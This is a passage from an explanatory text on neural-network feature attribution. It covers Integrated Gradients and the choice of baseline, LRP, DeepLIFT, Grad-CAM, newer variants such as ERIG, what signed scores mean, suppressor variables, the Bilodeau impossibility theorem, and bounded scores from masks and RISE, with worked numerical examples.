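Other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with interchangeable roles and equal values. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages over many paths, one for each order in which the features can switch from their baseline values to their input values.

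Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients returns (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline, while the Shapley value is (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them partly subjective. Their stronger objections to the Shapley value are that it takes too much computation for images and relies on unrealistic inputs.

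### What the baseline does to an image

Each score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so a pixel that is the same in the photograph and the baseline scores zero, however strongly the network responds to it. If the photograph shows a black cat against a light wall and the baseline is black, the cat's black pixels score zero, and only the wall and the lighter details can get nonzero scores for "cat".

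If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the middle of the cat is still black in it, so it still scores close to zero, and the scores concentrate on the outline, the whiskers and other fine detail. If the network can recognise the cat in the blurred copy, f(x′) is already high, and the scores divide up only what the detail adds to the output. An average of many photographs is usually close to a uniform grey. The cat and the wall both differ from grey, so both can get scores, but a grey cat would mostly score close to zero. Sarpong and Commey list blurred and average images among the common baselines, but these only change which pixels the method cannot score and do not remove the problem.

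Sundararajan and colleagues say that a good baseline should contain no signal and give a network output near zero. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring the network's score for "elephant" to zero. If that photograph were the baseline, traces of the microscope would appear in the explanation of an elephant. Black images and random noise both meet the conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues chose black partly because it may show edges more cleanly.

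If the baseline is a single average image, the scores sum to f(x) minus the network's output for that image. Some methods, such as expected gradients, instead repeat the calculation with many training images as baselines and average the scores, which then sum to f(x) minus the average output for those images. These two totals can differ, and they are the same in the loan model only because that model is linear.

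The effect is easier to measure in tabular data. In Koenen and Wright's simulated data, X₂ averages 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. For a row where X₂ is 2, its score in a well-fitted network is about 2 with a baseline of zeros and about 0 with a baseline of column averages. Changing the baseline alone can therefore change how features rank by the size of their scores.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

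Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output, which it calls relevance, and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, to the input. Each unit divides the relevance it receives from the layer above among its own inputs, in proportion to what each contributed.

For example, a neuron may have two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 2 and −1. The inputs contribute 2 and −1, so the output is 1. The neuron's relevance is also 1, and each input's share of it is the input's contribution divided by the output. The inputs therefore receive 2 and −1, which still add up to 1, even though the first input receives more relevance than the neuron had.

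In a full network, unit i collects relevance from every unit j in the next layer:

R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / (Σ_k x_k w_kj + b_j) ] × R_j

Here w_ij is the weight from i to j, and b_j is the constant added at unit j. If the contributions almost cancel, the shares become very large. With weights 2 and −1.99, they would be 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. ε-LRP keeps the shares finite by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to the denominator, but some relevance is lost. With ε = 0.25, the neuron in the first example passes down 1.6 and −0.8, which sum to 0.8. Other rules weight positive and negative contributions differently or keep only the positive ones.

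Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input with one change to backpropagation. At each nonlinear unit, it uses the ratio of the unit's output to its input in place of the slope. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is not. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient × input, apart from the effect of ε, and has the same problem with saturation.

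With other units, the ratio of output to input can be far larger than the slope. A sigmoid unit outputs ½ when its input is 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful maps in networks built from sigmoids, and they suspect these very large ratios are the reason.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the network, but it distributes a difference from a baseline, which they call a reference. It has three steps:

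1. Run the reference through the network and record the value of every unit.
2. Run the actual input and compute how far each unit has moved from its reference value.
3. Go backwards from the output. At each nonlinear unit, use the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, where backpropagation would use the slope.

This procedure for nonlinear units is the Rescale rule. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), with a reference of zeros, the sum moves from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. The ratio of the output's change to the sum's change is ½, so each feature gets a score of ½, whereas the gradient and single-feature removal both gave zero. The rule also removes the jump in the score for ReLU(x − 10), which is 0.01 at x = 10.01.

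Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black reference for handwritten digits because those images have a black background. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence being explained.

According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), the Rescale rule amounts to applying Integrated Gradients separately at each layer. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass for each reference, and Ancona and colleagues found that it approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests. For min(x₁, x₂), the Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller feature. Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately and comes closer to the Shapley value.

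The approximation fails in networks that multiply the values of units, as some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). The output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1). If the backward pass uses ordinary slopes at the multiplication, each feature gets a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2. Removing one feature at a time causes the same double counting.

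### Grad-CAM

Maps of pixel scores tend to look noisy. Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise by scoring larger regions. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps: grids of numbers that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the method in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in every feature map of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer.
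2. Average the gradients within each feature map, to get one weight for each map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results position by position, and set negative totals to zero.

Suppose one feature map responds to ears with strength 4 in the top left corner and has weight 0.5, and another responds to wheels with strength 3 in the bottom right corner and has weight −1. The totals are 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The heat map for "cat" shows the ears but not the wheels, because the last step removes negative totals, which are evidence against the class.

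The heat map is only as fine as the layer it comes from. If the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions and the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, the map has one value for each block of 16 × 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which can make it look more precise than it is. An earlier layer gives a finer map, but its feature maps are usually less closely related to the class. The averaging in the second step also loses information. If a pattern raises the class score in one half of the image and lowers it equally in the other, its average gradient is zero and the map omits it.

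*Grad-CAM* reports that its heat maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. The method also works for networks that caption images or answer questions about them, as long as the networks contain convolutional layers.

### Completeness and equivalent networks

Two networks can be written differently and still give the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that their scores should then be the same too, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Training can end with different internal weights that compute the same function, and a difference in scores would reflect nothing in the model's behaviour. They offer this pair as a test:

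network A: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

network B: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Networks A and B differ only in where they subtract the 1. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). Integrated Gradients returns (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT returns (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, because it computes a ratio at each unit and the units in the two networks take different values. Both DeepLIFT vectors sum to 1, so a completeness check does not detect the problem.

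Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different scores for the two networks, but this depends on how the rule treats the constant. If the rule spreads the constant's share of relevance over the features, the scores match DeepLIFT's. If the share stays with the constant, as in the formula above, both networks get (3, −1), the same as gradient × input. An analyst who reports "LRP scores" therefore needs to state which rule was used. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists DeepLIFT and LRP as methods that lack implementation invariance.

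| Method | Do the scores sum to output minus baseline output? | Same scores for equivalent networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Only in special cases | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes, up to numerical error | Yes |
| ε-LRP | Only in special cases | Not in general |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes, unless units multiply | Not in general |
| Grad-CAM | No | No, depends on the layer |

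If a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and it has no additive constants (biases), doubling its input doubles its output, so its slopes are the same all along the line from zero to the input. With a baseline of zeros, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP with a negligible ε then give identical scores, and all of them satisfy completeness. When these four methods disagree on a ReLU network at a zero baseline, the disagreement therefore comes from the biases.

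### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to make gradient scores less noisy. A deep network's gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical images, and averaging them along a path removes only some of this noise. SmoothGrad, an older method, averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, which multiplies the computation required.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how integrated gradients divides the change in output among the features at each step along the path. Their method, ERIG, gives each feature a share proportional to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is the slope for feature i and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, and a low one gives almost all of the change to the features with the steepest slopes. The shares sum to 1 at every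 step, so the scores satisfy completeness.

ERIG was compared with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods on six image classifiers, usually with τ = 3. In tests that add or delete pixels in order of their scores, ERIG was about level with the best competitor, with an average lead of 0.44%. Its scores matched the outlines of objects better. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, the figures for the network ResNet101 were all low: 0.16 for ERIG, 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for Integrated Gradients.

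Myana and colleagues claim their largest gain in stability, meaning how little the scores change when the image changes slightly. They report an average improvement of about 47 times over the next-best method, but two of their three measures use the absolute size of the change in scores, which favours methods with small scores. The third adjusts for the size of the scores, and on it the gain ranges from about 1.4 to 13 times across the six classifiers.

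Spreading credit evenly is also an easy way to make scores stable, but it can obscure which features lowered the output and which had no effect. For example, the model f = 2x₁ − x₂ does not use a third feature, x₃. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients returns (2, −1, 0), while ERIG with τ = 3 returns about (0.61, 0.23, 0.16). ERIG thus gives positive scores to both x₂, which lowered the output, and x₃, which had no effect. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes signs less informative, and they tested a version that gives each share the sign of its slope. That version outlined objects better on the overlap measure, at 0.18 to 0.25, but did worse on every pixel test and every stability measure. It also loses completeness, since its shares no longer sum to 1.

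ERIG's scores don't contain the factor x_i − x′_i, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score even when the baseline is black. The baseline still determines which images lie along the path, and Myana and colleagues tested twelve baselines on two networks. Single-colour baselines gave similar overlap with the objects. Gaussian noise cut the overlap from 0.13 to 0.03 on EVA-02, a transformer, but barely changed it on ResNet101, so a baseline that works for one network may fail for another.

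Transformers also pose a problem for backward rules, because their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and this kind of multiplication breaks DeepLIFT's completeness. Myana and colleagues describe several responses. AttnLRP adds relevance rules for attention, LibraGrad rebalances the gradients as they flow back through a transformer, and DAVE breaks down the gradients of image transformers, taking account of their distribution. ERIG uses the network's exact gradients instead. Myana and colleagues suggest combining it with LibraGrad's corrected gradients but have not tested this.

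## What positive, negative and zero scores mean

Two attribution methods can give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. For the model f(x) = −2x at the input x = −1, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is −2. Its negative sign means that increasing x would lower the output. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give +2, because the output is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Their positive sign means that the current value of x raises the output above its baseline value.

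### Direction and contribution

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its slope times its distance from the baseline. The contribution therefore has the same sign as the slope when the feature is above its baseline, and the opposite sign when it is below. The refused loan applicant had an above-average debt ratio, which scored −0.25. A below-average debt ratio would get a positive score, but the slope would still be negative, so more debt would lower the model's output.

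In a curved model, a feature's contribution and the slope at the input can have opposite signs even when the feature is above its baseline. For f(x) = (x − 1)², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.5, the slope at the input is +1, but the output falls from 1 at the baseline to 0.25 at the input, so the contribution is −0.75.

The size of a score also depends on whether it measures the effect of a small change in a feature or the feature's contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, their contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first.

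Descriptions in applied work can blur this distinction. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks, and describes a positive attribution as one where the feature "generally increases" the output. That is accurate if "the feature" means the patient's current reading, but a clinician could easily take it to mean that a higher reading brings a higher risk. If low blood oxygen is dangerous, a low reading gets a positive score, even though raising it would lower the predicted risk.

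### What the sign depends on

A different baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. For f(x) = −2x at x = −1, the output is 2. The score is +2 against a baseline of 0, where the output is 0, and −2 against a baseline of −2, where the output is 4. In a loan model that favours high incomes, an applicant may earn less than the average applicant but more than the average refused applicant. The income score is then negative if the baseline is the average applicant and positive if it is the average refused applicant. The gradient uses no baseline, so its sign does not depend on one.

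The sign also depends on the class and on whether the output is a logit or a probability. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and fox, and both logits are 0 at the baseline. An animal's pointed ears raise the cat logit to 1 and the fox logit to 3. The ears score +1 for the cat logit, but the probability of "cat" falls from 0.50 to 0.12, so they score −0.38 for the cat probability.

Colour images add another choice, because most methods compute a separate score for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. If these are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, their sum is −0.1, but keeping only the score with the largest absolute value gives +0.3. A heat map with the usual colours would show the pixel in blue for the sum and in red for the largest score. Of these two methods, only adding the scores preserves completeness.

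### Scores that are never negative

Saliency maps use absolute gradients, so the brightest region in a map for "cat" may be where brightening the image would make "cat" less likely. The map shows what the network is sensitive to, but doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Grad-CAM's last step sets negative totals to zero. In the earlier example, the wheels have a total of −3 for "cat", so on the finished map they look the same as a patch of empty sky with a total of 0. Reversing the signs of the weights before the last step shows the evidence against the class instead. The wheels then get 3, and the ears, which had a total of 2, get zero.

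Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation discard negative contributions at every layer. The αβ rule divides α times a neuron's relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and −β times that relevance among the inputs with negative contributions. Since α − β = 1, the total does not change. With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores of 2 and −1 that the basic rule gave in the preceding section become 1 and 0. They still sum to 1, so checking the total does not reveal that the rule has dropped the negative evidence.

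With other settings, the negative scores remain, but their size depends on the setting as well as the network. For a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 and a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives scores of 3 and −1, while α = 2 and β = 1 give 4 and −2.

Positive-only rules can also lose evidence in favour of a class when a feature supports the class by weakening evidence against it. In a network with one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x), and output 2 − h, raising x from 0 to 0.5 lowers h from 1 to 0.5, which raises the output from 1 to 1.5. The basic rule gives x a score of +0.5. With α = 1 and β = 0, the hidden unit gets no relevance because it lowers the output, so x gets a score of zero.

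Deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to relevance propagation, produces only positive maps because it assumes that the input contains no negative evidence. Ancona and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold in their tasks.

### Three ways to read a negative score

Analysts who rank features by signed scores must decide how a negative score compares with a zero. Suppose a model takes three yes-or-no features, returns 1 if at least one of the first two is 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores the third. All combinations are equally common. At the input (1, 0, 1), the Shapley values are 0.375, −0.125 and 0. Ranking by the raw scores puts the second feature below the third. Setting negative scores to zero ties them, and taking absolute values puts the second feature above the third.

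Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) compared these three readings in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They generated 21 datasets from logic gates so that they could work out which features each answer required. Some features fed into AND, OR or XOR gates, where XOR was true if exactly one of its inputs was true. Most datasets combined the results in a final gate. Other features had no effect on the answer, and their scores served as a baseline for the rest.

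They trained small convolutional networks and transformers on these tasks and scored the features with 14 methods. The main results use only networks that classified every test example correctly, about three quarters of the total. A method failed on an example if at least one feature that the answer required scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant feature. For each method, Schwenke and Atzmueller chose the reading with the fewest failures:

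| Best reading | Methods |
|---|---|
| As given | Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, attention weights, three transformer versions of LRP, SHAP-IQ |
| Cut to zero | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, feature permutation, standard LRP |
| Absolute value | Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, deconvolution |

SHAP-IQ computes Shapley-style scores for combinations of features. Feature permutation shuffles a feature's values among the examples. Guided Grad-CAM and deconvolution use modified backward passes.

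Some results in this table follow from how the methods and the measure are defined. Attention weights and Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so all three readings are the same for them. Setting negative scores to zero can create ties but cannot move a required feature below an irrelevant one, so if ties do not count as failures, this reading cannot do worse than taking the scores as given. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest instead that KernelSHAP did better with negative scores set to zero because the networks had learned less from negative examples, but they did not test this.

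Integrated Gradients did best when its scores were read as absolute values, so some required features must have had negative scores that were larger in size than the scores of the irrelevant features. An analyst who kept only the positive scores would have missed these features. DeepLIFT often approximates Integrated Gradients closely, yet it did best with a different reading, so no simple rule covers even these two related methods.

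No interpretation of the scores made them reliable. Even with the best interpretation for each method, Integrated Gradients failed on 26% of examples, KernelSHAP on 45% and SHAP-IQ on 52%, with both classes weighted equally. These failure rates may be slightly too low, because Schwenke and Atzmueller used the same measure to choose the interpretations.

### Magnitude and direction in a language model

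*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) tested the size and the sign of scores separately on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The features were patterns inside the model rather than words. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of mostly zero values, supplied 32,768 of these features from one layer.

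They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They then scored the features with SHAP and other methods and compared the scores with the effects of steering. Steering means raising one feature's value inside GPT-2 and recording how the logit for "wonderful" changes relative to the logit for "awful".

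The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects across 116 features. A value of 1 means the scores and the effects have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The magnitude column uses absolute values, and the direction column keeps the signs. An asterisk marks correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe and score | Magnitude | Direction |
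|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear, probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient × (input − baseline) | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP's scores were thus somewhat related to how strongly a feature affected GPT-2, but the study detected no relation between the scores and the direction of the effect. The linear probe's weights showed the opposite pattern.

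The difference between direction and contribution explains much of this. Steering raises a feature and records which way the output moves, and a weight also indicates that direction. The SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, each average equals the weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is small and its sign is largely random. The averaged score can therefore have the wrong sign for predicting the effect of steering even if the weight has the right one.

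Scores for single sentences did somewhat better than averaged scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off the active features in each of 100 sentences, one at a time. The directional correlation averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. An active feature is usually above its background mean, so its score for that sentence usually has the same sign as its weight.

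The scores were also better at detecting added text than missing text. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short phrase with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, a feature whose value had changed outranked an unaffected feature 79% of the time. When they instead deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, this happened 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These results come from one model, one layer and one task, and the correlations are weak. In ten repetitions with random sets of 20 features, none of the individual results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The SHAP scores also describe the probes, whereas the steering effects came from GPT-2 itself. A probe may rely on patterns that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, and a SHAP score that describes the probe correctly would then count as a failure.

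### Suppressor variables

A feature that is unrelated to the target can still get a negative weight if it improves the model's predictions. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure also rises with age, a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of the blood pressure that age accounts for. Age then gets a negative weight, although a patient's age alone would not help predict the disease.

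In the simplest case, the target is a signal, and the model receives two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The signal and the noise are independent. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, and x₂ has a weight of −1 even though it contains no information about the target. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give these scores:

| Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
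|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The target and the prediction are the same in both rows, but the score of x₂ changes sign with the noise.

Conditional removal does not solve this. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal spread, the conditional Shapley values for the first row are 2.75 and 0.25. Knowing x₂ alone reveals nothing about the signal, but once x₁ is known, x₂ reveals how much of x₁ is noise. The score of x₂ changes from negative to positive.

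A suppressor can have a larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues also consider a case where the noise in x₁ and x₂ is correlated but not identical. The best linear model gives x₂ a weight of −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of the noise in the two features. If c is 0.8 and the noise in x₁ has twice the spread of the noise in x₂, the weight of x₂ is −1.6 times that of x₁.

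Haufe and colleagues consider nonzero scores for suppressors an error for most purposes. They propose that a feature should get a significant nonzero score only if it has a statistical association with the target. Gradients, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP fail this requirement. If age is a suppressor, a doctor who sees a high score for it might reject a good model, or a researcher might start looking for an effect of age on the disease. A nonzero weight for sex in a hiring model does not show whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from another column.

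A weight of −1 for x₂ is correct for someone who wants to know what the formula does, because the output falls by 1 when x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same. Janzing and colleagues' case for interventional removal supports this view, since it rests on treating the numbers entered into the model as the causes of its output. A developer who deleted x₂ because an explanation gave it a score of zero would put the noise back into the predictions.

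Haufe and colleagues accept that removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, and that most attribution methods aim only to find the features a model uses. But they point out that x₂ does not change alone in the real world. If the noise rises by 1, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. They therefore question whether it makes sense to say that the model bases its decision on x₂.

Both sides describe the model correctly, but one considers a change to a single number in the input, and the other considers a change in the world that produces both numbers. It is an error to use the score of x₂ as evidence about the target, as in medical research or advice to a patient. But when someone is checking or simplifying the formula, it would be wrong to give x₂ a score of zero.

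The Pattern approach measures how each feature, taken separately, is associated with the output of a fitted linear model. It gives x₂ a score of zero here because the noise is unrelated to the output. Newer versions extend it to nonlinear models and to explanations of single inputs. Like DFAX, these methods have the drawback that a feature the model never uses can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with one the model does use.

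### What the impossibility theorem proves

A contribution may give no information about how the output would respond to a change, even with a single feature and no noise. The three small networks below have an input of 3 and a baseline of 0. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so every complete method gives the same score.

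| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first two networks have the same score, but raising x from 3 would increase the output of one and decrease the output of the other. The third has a score of zero but the steepest slope.

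Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, January 2024) prove a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The theorem requires the class of possible models to be rich enough, as neural networks are, that a model's behaviour near the explained input can vary independently of its behaviour farther away. The baseline must also extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

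Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a certain feature or that it falls. The rule has one worst-case rate of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and another when the second is true. Under the conditions of the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1 for any rule, and tossing a coin already achieves 1 because it is right half the time in both cases.

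This result describes the worst case, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients may still do better than guessing on some models, including typical ones. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact weight. But the failures also occur with simple models such as (x − 1)², where the score in the earlier example was −0.75 and the slope was +1.

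Without further knowledge of the model, a positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, a zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a larger score does not imply a steeper response. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a different decision. The other is the search for spurious features, where a score near zero might lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a model does not use, for example, a hospital's label on an X-ray.

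The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the exact slope at the input, but the slope may change a short distance away.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose that users first define their question and then run the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They report that this simple approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. If a refused applicant wants to know whether fewer missed payments would change the decision, the lender can find out without a score for missed payments by running the model with one fewer, then two fewer, and checking whether the output reaches 0.45. This is easy for one column, but the number of runs grows quickly when many columns can change at once.

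## Bounded and normalised scores

Some attribution methods define their scores so that they always fall within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Others produce unbounded scores, which an analyst may then rescale, for example so that the largest becomes 1. The two kinds can look alike in a chart, but rescaling discards information from the original scores.

### Probabilities and logits

If the explained output is a probability, every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1. The value function v(S) then lies between 0 and 1, so adding a feature to any subset changes v(S) by at most 1 in either direction. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, with weights that sum to 1, so it lies in the same range. A feature scores exactly 1 only if adding it to any subset of the other features raises the probability from 0 to 1.

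A logit can be any number, so its Shapley values have no fixed bound. In a two-class model whose logit is the logarithm of the odds, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but about 2.3 to the logit. Sarpong and Commey define a classifier's output as its logit, so the Shapley values in their framework have no fixed bound either.

Completeness alone does not guarantee the bound. Suppose a model passes 100x₁ − 100x₂ through a sigmoid to get a probability. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives (25, −25), because the slopes in x₁ and x₂ are 25 and −25 all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are about (0.5, −0.5). Both pairs sum to zero, as completeness requires, because the probability is 0.5 at both ends of the line.

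The possible range of scores doesn't show which scores are unusually large. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined SHAP scores from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, "memorable" scored 0.48, which is less than half the maximum, yet only about 0.2% of words scored that high. Other strongly positive words rarely did. Among words more positive than "memorable", only 3.1% scored between 0.48 and 1, and a range that covered 90% of them had to start at −0.01.

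### Learned image masks

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, explain an image classifier with a soft mask. A weight of 1 leaves a pixel as it is, a weight of 0 deletes it, and a weight in between deletes it partly, by blurring it or mixing it with noise or a constant colour. The method looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class probability collapse. It does this by choosing the mask m that minimises

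λ × Σ(1 − m_i) + f(photograph altered by m)

The first term penalises deleting pixels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fong and Vedaldi start from a simple circular mask and improve it with 300 steps of gradient descent. They also describe the reverse problem of finding the smallest part of the photograph that keeps the probability high. The finished heat map shows 1 − m, so the deleted regions are bright.

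The method restricts these weights to between 0 and 1, and they do not measure contributions to the output. Suppose that deleting three regions would lower the probability by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 respectively, that these effects add up, and that the mask has one weight for each region. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 for each deleted region, only the first two deletions lower the probability by more than the penalty, so the map shows 1, 1 and 0. With λ = 0.3, it shows 1, 0 and 0. A region that counts against the class also gets 0, because deleting it would raise the probability. In real networks, regions interact and intermediate weights occur, but these weights still measure how much of a region is deleted.

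Gradient descent can also find masks that fool the network instead of removing the object. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp patterns to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi reduce this problem by learning a coarse mask, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring weights and shifting the photograph slightly at random during the search.

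Anyone can test a learned mask by editing the photograph. In one example, the mask for "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon more than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon had more effect on the network's output. Methods for graphs learn similar masks, often with a weight for each edge.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use many random masks instead of one learned mask. Each starts as a coarse grid whose cells are kept with a fixed probability. The method enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, shifts it by a random distance, darkens the photograph accordingly and runs the classifier. The score of pixel i is

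S_i = E[ f(x ⊙ M) × M_i ] / E[ M_i ]

where M is a random mask, ⊙ multiplies the photograph by it pixel by pixel, and E is the average over masks. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is the average output over the masks that keep the pixel. Covert and colleagues point out that enlarging the grid produces values between 0 and 1, so for real RISE masks this reading is only approximate.

An average of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, although an estimate from a finite number of masks can slightly exceed 1. An irrelevant pixel scores the average output over all masks, not 0. In the earlier two-feature example, the outputs were 0.2 with no features, 0.5 with only feature 1, 0.3 with only feature 2, and 0.9 with both. If each feature stays with probability ½, RISE gives feature 1 the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.70, and feature 2 the average of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 0.60. A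 third feature with no effect would score 0.475, the average of all four outputs. A feature that lowered the output would score below this average, but usually still above 0.

Subtracting the average output when a feature is absent removes this offset. The scores become 0.45 and 0.25, the same as LIME's when all masks have equal weight, and an irrelevant feature scores 0.

The exact range also depends on the version of the formula. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks for each image but omits the division by E[M_i]. In the two-feature example, leaving it out halves the scores to 0.35 and 0.30. The order of the scores stays the same as long as every pixel has the same chance of being kept, but they are no longer average outputs.

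*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to explain the distance between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent, for example, an image and a caption. The distances for different masks typically differed by less than 0.0001, so weighting the masks by distance gave them almost equal weights. Meijer and Bos therefore ranked the masks by distance, added up the 10% at each end and subtracted one sum from the other. The resulting map is signed. For a photograph of a bee compared with one of a fly, the wings appear in red because they bring the two embeddings closer, and the stripes appear in blue because they push them apart. Since the method uses only the ranks, the colours cannot show how much the masks changed the distance.

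### Attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer updates a token's vector with a weighted sum over the tokens it can draw on:

output = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_n u_n

Here u_j is a transformed version of token j's vector, and α_j is its attention weight. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The model already computes them, so reading them off needs no extra computation.

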